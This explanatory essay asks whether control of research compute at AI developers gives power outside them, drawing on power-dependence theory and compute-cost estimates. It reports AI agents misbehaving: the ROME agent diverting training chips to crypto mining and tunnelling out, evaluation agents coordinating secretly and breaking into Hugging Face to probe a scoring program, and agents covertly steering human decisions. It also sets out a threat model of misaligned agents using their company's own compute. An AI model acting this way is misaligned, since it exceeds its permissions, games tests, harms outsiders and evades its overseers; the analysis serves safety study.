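# Does control of research compute inside an AI developer give power outside it?

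## What is research compute, and who inside an AI developer controls it?

Research compute is the processing capacity on AI chips that an AI developer uses for experiments, trial training runs and generating training data. It excludes the capacity used to train the final version of a model and to run that model for customers. Analysts measure compute in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), in the electrical power the chips draw, or in H100-equivalents, which express the capacity of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s so that they can be compared.

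AI agents, which are models that take actions over many steps with tools such as a code editor, now do a growing share of the work that runs on research compute. Whether control over such compute gives anyone power outside the company is an open question. Experiments run on this compute shape later models, which many people use and which earn the company its money. But the chips run only jobs submitted through one company's accounts, and a sceptic can fairly object that an allocation of chip-hours there can't be exchanged for anything elsewhere.

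### From an idea to a released model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text or solves tasks well. Suppose a researcher thinks a new order for the training data would make a model better at mathematics. Testing this at full size would cost too much, so she trains two small models that differ only in the order of their data and compares their scores. Many ideas fail this test. If the new order scores higher, she repeats the comparison with larger models, because gains in small models can disappear in larger ones.

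Training is only part of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) lists the other steps: researchers write evaluations to judge the model, build infrastructure to test the improvement at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and integrate successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

Shortly before a developer commits to a large model, it usually does trial runs called "derisking runs". Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, counts these as experiments and uses "final training run" only for the run that produces the released version. Inference comes after release and means running the trained model, either for customers or for the developer's own agents. An agent that does research can therefore use compute both for the inference that produces its reasoning and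 code and for the experiments it launches.

### How much compute goes to experiments

Developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute. The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports put OpenAI's spending that year at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference, with a further $1 billion for research compute that the company spread in its accounts over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which gave $2 billion of research compute. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch combined them as $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

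Of that $5 billion, only about $500 million went to final training runs. Epoch estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $346 million. The company-wide totals are based on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The totals presumably omit what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

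Evidence from one company in one year is weak. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extends the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, although OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times as large as either of the others.

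Because both Chinese companies publish most of their models, Denain and Wu could estimate how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) each final run took, and turn that into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. With the chip that Denain and Wu assume, a run of 10²⁴ operations at 25% utilisation needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, or about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. To test how much their estimates could vary, they drew utilisation and price at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times, and the results varied widely. The cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and that model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated final training compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is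 if anything too low, because the total still includes the company's spending on Hailuo research.

The shares also measure dollars rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during research, between runs or after a failed job, so research probably accounts for a smaller share of operations than of spending. Still, even the highest of the three estimates puts final runs at less than a quarter of R&D compute spending.

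Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the size of five developers' chip fleets at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
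| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time. Measured as electrical power, it was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI laboratory and everything else. Epoch also finds that OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas R&D had the larger share in 2024. Half of OpenAI's fleet would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents. That is only a rough guide to its R&D capacity, because the even split describes the whole year and the fleet had grown quickly by December.

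### Owning, allocating and using

Different people hold three kinds of control over these chips. The first is ownership, and the owner is often a company other than the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use; Epoch AI names Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that rent it to them. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs work inside parent companies that have enormous numbers of chips. An owner sets the terms of the lease and can in principle end the supply, but it does not choose the experiments.

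The developer's leadership divides the compute between customers and research, and then among teams and projects. It can change the division quickly, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it moved chips from its Astra model to other models within a week. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, finds that humans still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to start a costly training run or release a model. The decision-makers it names are chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers responsible for a company's scaling policy.

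Day-to-day use is controlled by whoever has an account and a compute budget, which is an amount of compute they may use without further approval. To run an experiment, a researcher writes a job, which consists of a program and a request for, say, 64 chips for twelve hours. She submits it under her account, which identifies her and determines which clusters and data she may use. A scheduler, the software that allocates chips on a shared cluster, checks the request against her team's budget. If the budget covers it, the job enters a queue ordered by priority, so a test run for a flagship model may run before a speculative experiment that has waited longer. On many clusters, an urgent job can also interrupt a less urgent one. When a job ends, its chips become available for other jobs. Shared clusters generally work this way, though developers publish little about their own budgets and priority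 rules. An AI agent follows the same steps, using either its own account or the credentials of the person who started it.

A user controls chips only while her job runs. She keeps the results, but people above her can cut her compute budget before the next job. Formal authority does not fully determine who gets compute, because the people who allocate it depend on others to prepare their options. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents, covertly instructed to favor one option, advised human participants, who chose that option 86% of the time. An AI agent with no authority over compute allocation might still influence it by advising the people who decide.

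### How much of the use has passed to AI agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. According to its September post, in mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 of agent inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as three days of research output for each human day. That overstates the result, because the figure measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved.

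The numbers have risen quickly since. OpenAI published an update in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports its spending figures. The median researcher's spending rose from $1,500 a day in September to $2,400 in October, and the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 to $23,000. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds use doubling about monthly in the recent data as a whole, though the median researcher's spending rose only about 60% in October.

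The update also gives a figure of 5.7 agent-workdays, but its basis is less clear. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas…* (2026) reports it per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May, while Pistillo and colleagues at one point give it per workday of human labour. If Infobae is right, the figure per workday would be nearer 8, assuming a five-day week, so we can't safely compare 5.7 directly with September's 3.1.

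Agents still fail at some tasks researchers give them. Infobae reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks they completed without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, though OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from researchers delegating different tasks. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs on their own but only 35% of assignments to launch them, and launching runs is the task closest to control over compute. High-level planning was a very small fraction of the agents' output in OpenAI's September data, and people still set the research priorities.

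Anthropic instead measures how much of the work its model Claude directs. Its scale of automation runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while humans supervise, correct the course and approve the result. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude led 26% of AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and that about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any one time. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above; at level 3, agents do large pieces of the work under close human direction. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

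Pistillo and colleagues take the rise to 26% as a sign that agents are taking over important decisions. Anthropic's definition supports a weaker claim, because a human still approves the output at level 4. Pistillo and colleagues also describe decision-making as the least advanced part of the process, but they cite one Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and humans only set the direction.

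Outside checks on such figures are scarce. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that sharing what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

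### Agents' spending and agents' control

None of these figures measures how much experimental compute the agents control. OpenAI's dollar amounts are the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that developers use to meter inference, so they measure how much the agents read, reasoned and wrote. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats research labour and R&D compute as separate inputs. Labour, whether human or AI, supplies ideas and code, and compute runs the tests, so token spending counts as labour.

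The two amounts can differ greatly. At $2 per chip-hour, $2,400 would pay for 50 H100s for a day, though the inference billed at that price probably used fewer, since list prices normally include a margin. A one-day experiment on 1,000 H100s costs $48,000 at the same rate, and an agent can launch it with a command that costs almost nothing in tokens. Another agent might use $23,000 of tokens to repair code and never start a training run.

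Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much compute for experiments AI agents can allocate at their own discretion, and what access the agents have to training runs and evaluation suites. They want this reported alongside the level of automation, because an agent's independence matters more when it can also run large experiments and start further agents without approval. An agent with the narrow job of making code run faster on AI chips can affect how efficiently models run, while an automated researcher with a large compute budget could affect how the company trains and tests a successor model.

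The report cites no developer that already publishes this number, and neither OpenAI's September post nor the press accounts of its November update contain it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR's assessment of Anthropic was originally meant to verify how much compute went to safety work, but that part was dropped midway. The closest figure in OpenAI's September post is the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August 2026. This figure does not separate the experiments that agents chose from those that people ordered, and OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly over the same period.

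## What would count as turning compute into power?

Power is the ability to get outcomes that depend on other people, including against their wishes. An AI agent could use a great many chips without changing what anybody outside the company does. So even if a developer published how many chip-hours its agents could use at their own discretion, readers would still not know how much power the agents had.

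### Power as another person's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) objected to calling people powerful without saying over whom. Someone can dominate one person and give way to another, so power belongs to a relation between people or groups. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. This power exists even if A never makes a demand and nobody sees it.

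The source of A's power is B's dependence. B depends on A when A can help or hinder B in reaching some goal. The more B cares about the goal, the greater the dependence; the more easily B can reach it without A, the smaller. Emerson's premise is that power and dependence are equal:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

The same equation holds in the other direction, so each party can have power over the other, and the stronger party's advantage is the difference between the two amounts. In Emerson's example, a builder needs a loan, and the lender's power over him rises with his desire for the house and falls as other lenders become available.

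Emerson left open how the two factors combine. The political scientist David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), measured one party's dependence on a relationship by what it would lose by going without it. Spending is a poor guide to this loss, since a country that could easily forgo imported oil does not depend on it, however large the bill. Suppose a firm pays an AI developer $10 million a year for the use of a model, and a rival offers an equally good one for $10.5 million a year plus $200,000 in switching costs. Losing the first supplier would cost the firm about $700,000 in the first year, so the developer could press it for concessions worth roughly that much, which is far less than the $10 million the firm pays.

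Such power can also shrink. Emerson listed four changes that make an unequal relation more equal. The weaker party can want less of what the stronger party supplies, or get it elsewhere. It can give the stronger party something that party comes to value, often status. It can also join with others in the same position, so that the stronger party has no alternative to dealing with them. The firm in the example might use less AI, buy from the rival or bargain jointly with other customers. So a developer's power over its customers this year is weak evidence of its power over them next year.

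### A good hand for a different game

Baldwin argued that a claim about power is incomplete unless it specifies who is subject to the power (its domain) and what they do differently because of it (its scope). A head of research who decides when two hundred colleagues can run their experiments might have no influence over a regulator.

Analysts who leave these out run into what Baldwin called "the paradox of unrealized power", in which an apparently strong actor loses to a weak one, as the United States did in Vietnam. One explanation is that the strong actor used its resources badly. Baldwin preferred the explanation that the resources never suited the task. He compared the loser to a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". A resource that helps with one task can even be a liability in another. Nuclear weapons may deter an attack, but a candidate for mayor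 of New Haven who threatened the voters with them would certainly lose.

Baldwin distrusted the first explanation because no outcome can refute it. If the actor fails, the analyst can blame the actor's skill or will and keep the same estimate of the actor's strength. Explanations that rely on "conversion", which here means the process by which control of one resource gives power of another kind, carry the same risk. Someone who believes that research compute gives power could answer every counterexample by saying that the holder had not converted it yet. A claim of conversion can be tested only if the person making it specifies beforehand who would gain power, over whom, in what matter and by what steps. An estimate of the holder's power also has to include the chance that those steps fail.

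### Can power be spent like money?

A resource is fungible if its holder can exchange it for other resources, or use it for other purposes, without great loss. Money is the standard example. Baldwin pointed out that the owner of an oil field has little trouble converting it into a factory, whereas a state able to deter a nuclear attack can't readily convert that ability into leadership of poorer countries. He accepted that time, information and a reputation for credible threats are useful in many settings, but thought no political resource was nearly as fungible as money.

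Robert Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, took the opposite side, arguing that military force affects matters far from the battlefield. A state that protects an ally can ask for economic concessions in return, and protection can also have the side effect of making allies feel secure enough to trade more freely with one another. Art is also among the scholars who hold that power becomes more fungible as it grows. On that view, a developer with a million chips could get things from a government that a developer with a thousand could not, even if each chip did the same work.

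In *Power and International Relations*, a later survey of the field, Baldwin replied that this confuses the amount of a resource with its fungibility. Rich people can buy more than poor people, but a rich person's dollar buys no more than anyone else's. Similarly, a million chips can run more experiments than a thousand, but each chip is no easier to exchange for something else.

This answers the claim about amounts well, but it is a weaker objection to Art's example of protection. The protector doesn't need a resource that works like money if its ally values protection enough to give up something else for it. Emerson's theory allows for this, because he deliberately let power extend beyond the matter in which the dependence arises. For example, someone who depends on another person for love and respect may let that person draw him into crime. So a resource that its holder can't exchange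 may still give broad power if someone outside depends heavily on what it produces.

Baldwin also proposed assuming that a resource works only in its own setting until evidence shows otherwise. That is a reasonable starting point for research compute, which can be used only through one company's accounts. The assumption favours the sceptical view that such compute has no political effect, but evidence about a particular way of using it to gain power outside the company can still overturn it.

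### What a compute budget lets its holder do

Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, divided the ownership of resources such as fishing grounds into five rights. People often hold some without the others. The same division applies to a shared compute cluster.

| Right | In a fishery | Who usually holds it over research compute |
|---|---|---|
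| Access | Entering the fishing ground | Anyone with an account on the cluster |
| Withdrawal | Taking fish | A user with a compute budget, who takes chip-hours |
| Management | Setting rules of use and making improvements | The developer's leadership and the staff who run the cluster |
| Exclusion | Deciding who may enter | The developer's leadership |
| Alienation | Selling or leasing the rights of management and exclusion | The owner of the chips, and the developer as far as its lease allows |

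Schlager and Ostrom called someone with only the rights of access and withdrawal an authorised user. A researcher with a compute budget is in that position, since she can use chip-hours but can't sell them or shut a colleague out of the cluster. This limits her power in Emerson's sense, because nobody depends on her for compute she has no right to withhold. An AI agent working through her credentials has even less power, because it can use the chips only while she and the company allow it.

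People with few formal rights can become powerful inside an organisation. David Mechanic (1962), in *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations*, argued that they do so when their superiors depend on them for information, equipment or access to other people. In one of his examples, physicians at a mental hospital spent little time on each ward and disliked administration, so the attendants took over some of the administrative work and gained a say in decisions about patients in return. If a physician broke this unspoken bargain, the attendants withheld information and stopped cooperating.

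An engineer who is the only person who knows how to restart a failed training run has this kind of power, whatever her job title. It is less clear whether AI agents have it. A company can replace one copy of a model with another in moments, so a single copy has little bargaining power. Replacing the whole model would be much harder if most of the research ran on it. But the company's dependence would give the agents power only if many copies withheld their work together, forming what Emerson called a coalition. Even then, they would have power only over the company. The hospital attendants Mechanic described gained influence over physicians on their own wards, but not over anyone outside the hospital.

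### The case of telescope time

Astronomers apply to a committee for time on a large telescope. The committee awards some of them a few hours or nights, which they can't sell, and then other astronomers use the telescope. In the 1990s, two rival teams used time on several telescopes, including the Hubble Space Telescope, to measure distant exploding stars. They found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and three of their leaders, Saul Perlmutter, Brian Schmidt and Adam Riess, shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics for the discovery.

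A resource can therefore have no exchange value and still be very productive. This can be true of an allocation of chip-hours, even if the sceptic is right that its holder can't trade it.

Producing something valuable is still different from gaining power. Anyone could read the two teams' papers, so other astronomers did not have to depend on the teams for the result. The teams' members gained standing, which amounts to power when a university wants to hire them or a committee relies on their judgement. Inside an AI developer, however, research results normally belong to the employer, which can keep them secret. Secrecy makes the results harder to get elsewhere, which in Emerson's terms increases other people's dependence on the company. The researcher, meanwhile, may get less public credit than an astronomer would.

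### Four tests of conversion

Four tests follow from these definitions. They apply to each of the four ways research compute might give power outside a developer: using or selling the compute directly, training models with it, influencing people through the released models, and strengthening the company's commercial and political position.

The first test is whether the effect reaches anyone outside the company, which is Baldwin's question about domain. An agent that moves its own experiment to the front of the queue gains something from its colleagues, but nobody outside has to do anything differently.

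The effect must also be large relative to the compute used. Baldwin's later survey lists both the probability of success and the cost to the person exercising power among the dimensions of power. Running 1,000 H100s for thirty days takes 720,000 chip-hours, or $1.44 million at $2 per chip-hour. If that run has a small effect on public opinion, the effect should be compared with what the same money would have achieved through advertising or lobbying.

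A third test is whether the effect serves the actor's goals. The survey notes that when the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to manage the American economy, it also affects countries it was not trying to influence. Some definitions of power include unintended effects like these. Such effects matter to the people affected, but they don't give the actor a way to get what it wants. An agent whose coding error reached millions of users would have a large effect but gain nothing from it.

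The last test is whether the effect lasts after the compute is gone. An advantage that depends on running jobs belongs in practice to whoever controls the budget. But a published discovery or a trained model can remain in use long after the chips are reassigned.

The same event can pass these tests for one party and fail them for another. Suppose an AI agent finds a training method that makes the next model much cheaper to run. The company can charge less than its rivals, and if customers come to rely on the model, the company gains power over them that lasts after the experiment ends. The researcher who supervised the agent might be promoted, and she could take what she learned to another employer if her contract allows it. The agent gains no power for itself, because it can't be promoted, be hired elsewhere, or own shares in the company.

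Now suppose the agent were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals the developer did not intend, and used its experiments to make the next model favour those goals. If nobody noticed the change and the company released the model, the change would have effects outside the company, which could continue after the agent lost access to the chips. Those effects would serve the agent's goals, possibly against the company's interests. A human insider could attempt the same thing for her own benefit. The company's sales might be the same in all of these cases, so evidence that research compute makes a developer more powerful does not show that whoever uses the compute also gains power.

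## Can the compute itself be sold, moved or used against outsiders?

Sceptics argue that a compute budget, however large, can't be exchanged for anything outside the company. The chips stay in a building that the budget holder may never visit. She can't save up chip-hours, because capacity that isn't used in a given hour is lost. She has no right to sell the capacity, and to sell it secretly she would have to run an outsider's work on the cluster, send the results out over a network that the company can monitor, and take payment without anyone asking where the money came from. An AI agent would find this even harder, since it can't sign a contract or open a bank account in its own name.

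This is a fairly good description of the position of someone who holds only an account, but not of someone who owns the chips. It also leaves out jobs that can reach computers outside the company.

### What a diverted week would fetch

An engineer or an agent with unsupervised use of 1,000 H100s for a week would have 168,000 chip-hours. Those chips would be about 0.06% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Renting the same capacity would cost $336,000 at $2 per chip-hour, a plausible price for an H100 in recent years.

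Large contracts signed in 2026 imply higher prices. SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, rents chips to other developers. The Next Web reports that Google pays it $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $11.50 per chip-hour. Anthropic's original contract was for $1.25 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, estimated that it covered roughly 325,000 chips, which is about $5.30 per chip-hour. Neither figure is the price of a bare H100, because newer chips do more work per hour and the contracts bundle the chips with other services.

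Someone selling diverted capacity couldn't charge close to these rates, because the buyer might lose the service at any moment, would have nobody to complain to, and could face prosecution. The seller would probably have to run a model on the chips and sell its answers, since letting strangers log in to the cluster would expose the scheme almost at once. At a 90% discount on the $2 price, the week would bring in about $34,000.

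Mining cryptocurrency removes the need to find a buyer. Miners earn new coins by running calculations that help maintain a currency's shared ledger. AI chips are badly suited to this. Bitcoin miners use chips designed for that one calculation, and Ethereum, once the main coin that people mined on graphics chips, ended mining in September 2022. Anyone with idle graphics chips can mine the smaller coins that remain, so competition pushes earnings down towards the cost of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them use up to about 118,000 kilowatt-hours in a week, which costs about $12,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

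| Use of 168,000 chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Rental at Google's rate | $11.50 | $1.9 million |
| Rental at Anthropic's original rate | $5.30 | $890,000 |
| Rental at a typical H100 rate | $2.00 | $336,000 |
| Illicit resale, assuming a 90% discount | $0.20 | $34,000 |
| Mining, assuming it earns only the cost of electricity | $0.07 | $12,000 |

The last two rows rest on assumptions rather than quoted prices, and either could be several times too low. Even if mining earned three times the cost of the electricity, it would recover only about a tenth of the $336,000. The $34,000 assumed for illicitly reselling a diverted week would rent the same 1,000 chips for about 17 hours.

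These figures support the sceptic's view that the sums are small. A thief could earn more by taking more chips, but other people's jobs would then wait longer and somebody would look for the cause. The sums would still matter to an agent with no money, because money, unlike chip-hours, can buy almost anything.

### The agent that mined on its training chips

One developer has reported an AI agent diverting chips in this way. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on a model called ROME, this happened while the model was learning to use software tools through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

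Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers that were training an AI agent. They included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic. In one case, it opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside Alibaba Cloud. The team also reports that chips assigned to training were diverted to mining.

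The matching timestamps and logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but much weaker evidence that it wanted money. The task prompts did not ask for mining, and the tasks did not require it. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour one of several "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. Some press coverage went further. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently worked out that more compute and money would help it complete its tasks. The team's account of the incident describes no such reasoning. The agent may instead have been trying out commands it had learned from public code, some of which installs mining software.

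The account leaves out which coin was mined, how much was earned and how long the mining lasted. Mining software pays into a digital wallet, and only someone with the wallet's key can spend the coins. Without knowing who held the key, we can't say that the agent gained anything. The developer lost training time it had paid for, and the team also worried about legal trouble and damage to its reputation.

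Research chips can be used for things other than research. The ROME agent used them that way without permission, which it could do because the training servers were connected to the internet.

### Renting out a whole data centre

An owner of compute can openly sell it or move it to other uses, which an account holder would have to do in secret. SpaceX told investors in its stock-market listing prospectus that it can use its chips for its own models, such as Grok 5, while also selling access to other companies (passage reproduced in Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) points out that SpaceX can also move capacity to Starlink, its satellite internet business.

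SpaceXAI's first big tenant was Anthropic, a direct competitor. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026. In May, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips that SpaceXAI had bought to develop its own model. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to ease limits on customers' use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*.

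The chips at Colossus 1 were better suited to inference than to training. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results, so the slowest ones hold up all the others. Inference is less affected because small groups of chips can answer separate requests without waiting for the rest. The mixture of chips that made Colossus 1 awkward for training Grok was therefore much less of a problem when Anthropic used it to serve customers, and SpaceX could earn money from the site even though the chips had become less useful for their original purpose.

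The deal has grown since May. Anthropic may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029 under terms in Anthropic's prospectus, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). A third tenant, the open-source AI startup Reflection, signed in June, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

| Tenant | Monthly payment | When either side may first give 90 days' notice |
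|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026 | After January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Google | $920 million | After 31 December 2026 |
| Reflection | $150 million | After the first three months |

At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX the $336,000 from the earlier example about every five minutes.

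The notice clause lets SpaceX take the capacity back. Musk said in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term and that he had warned Anthropic "we might need it back at some point", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts suggested that the contract would end by mid-2027. Infobae reports that Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Nobody had reported a cancellation notice by then.

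Such a clause can give an owner power over a tenant, because Anthropic would lose a great deal if a large supplier left and it couldn't find other chips within 90 days. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic warned investors its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its compute. Most of its commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft can't be cancelled, so SpaceX's right to leave is unusual among its large suppliers.

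SpaceX also depends on its customers. One of them, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in Fortune that SpaceX's flexibility could hurt it as well as help it, because its customers can leave on the same notice. How much SpaceX and Anthropic could demand of each other depends on how quickly each could find a replacement. While chips are scarce, SpaceX could probably find another tenant more easily than Anthropic could find another supplier.

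Having an account on Colossus doesn't give an engineer at SpaceXAI, or an agent working under her name, any of this bargaining power, because only the company can sign a lease or give notice to end one.

### How quickly OpenAI moved its chips

OpenAI moved chips away from Astra in August 2026 without selling any, and has published figures for the change. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's risk framework. OpenAI then required staff to run Astra in research environments with tighter security. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, on top of earlier cuts, while the number assigned to other classes of model rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

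The percentages also show roughly how large each group was. Suppose Astra-class models had 100 chips before the change. They lost 59, and other models gained about 50. If those 50 were a 17.2% increase, the other models must have started with about 290. The total therefore fell by about 2%, from about 390 to 380.

OpenAI concluded that compute stays valuable and flexible under new controls, because researchers find other uses for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that the figures show what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. Both readings are fair, but this was an easy test of flexibility. The figures cover only reinforcement learning, so the chips moved between similar kinds of work, under one management and on systems staff already knew. SpaceX's trouble with Colossus 1 suggests that some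 other changes of use would have been harder.

None of this gave anyone influence outside OpenAI, but it did weaken the position of the people who used the chips. The company could put most of the chips to other uses within a week, so it gave up little by taking them away from Astra. Anyone who hoped to bargain with a compute budget would face the same problem, because the leadership could give the chips to another team. Researchers on other models, and any agents working for them, gained capacity through a security decision they may have had no part in.

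### The break-in at Hugging Face

Chips can also affect outsiders without being sold, if the agents running on them can reach other people's computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

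METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. They apparently attacked another company, Hugging Face, for the sake of a test inside their own. This is the clearest case of research compute affecting an outsider against its wishes. It is a much weaker case of an agent gaining lasting power, because knowing how one test awards points is useful mostly for that test.

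Compute clearly helped, because a large group of agents can try many approaches at once and share what works. But 1,200 agents is a modest number compared with the roughly 30,000 that Anthropic has reported running at a time. Seven hundred agents took part in the break-in, but METR's counts don't establish how many were needed, and perhaps fifty would have been enough.

Without a route out of the test environment, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face even with ten times as many chips. Given that route, they might have succeeded with a tenth of the chips, though more slowly. OpenAI's response fits this reading. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service used in training, which provides the separate environments where agents run code. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions and expanded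 its monitoring. OpenAI also paused some training, but its lasting changes limited what agents could reach from the chips rather than how many chips it used.

The agents' skill also mattered, because a less capable model with the same chips and connection might have found no way in. That skill came from training, so the agents' success depended partly on compute that OpenAI had used months earlier.

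The break-in therefore narrows the sceptic's claim to chips with no outside connection, which can't harm outsiders directly however many of them an agent controls. But agents often need some connection to do their jobs, for example to download software or read documentation, and a developer that cuts them off completely makes them less useful. The danger of giving an agent a compute budget depends heavily on the agent's permissions, which the budget doesn't show.

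### Why an agent might prefer to stay

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that a misaligned agent might do better to stay inside the company than to escape, because the compute is there.

Shlegeris considered it a serious danger that AI agents might escape onto the internet, but he worried more about agents that broke into their company's own data centre and used its chips for their own purposes, because many more of them could work at once. He imagined a time when AI does nearly all the research at an AI company. The company might run 100,000 copies of a model, each working about 15 times as fast as a person, which would equal the working hours of about 1.5 million people. Escaped copies could rent or steal some chips and perhaps support themselves, but they would start with no money and no important secrets, and there would be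 few of them because running such a model takes a lot of hardware.

The cost of compute supports him. At $2 per chip-hour, an escaped agent would need about $840,000 a day to rent even 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If it raised the money by reselling stolen chip-hours at a 90% discount, it would have to steal ten for each one it rented, so it would do better to use the stolen ones itself.

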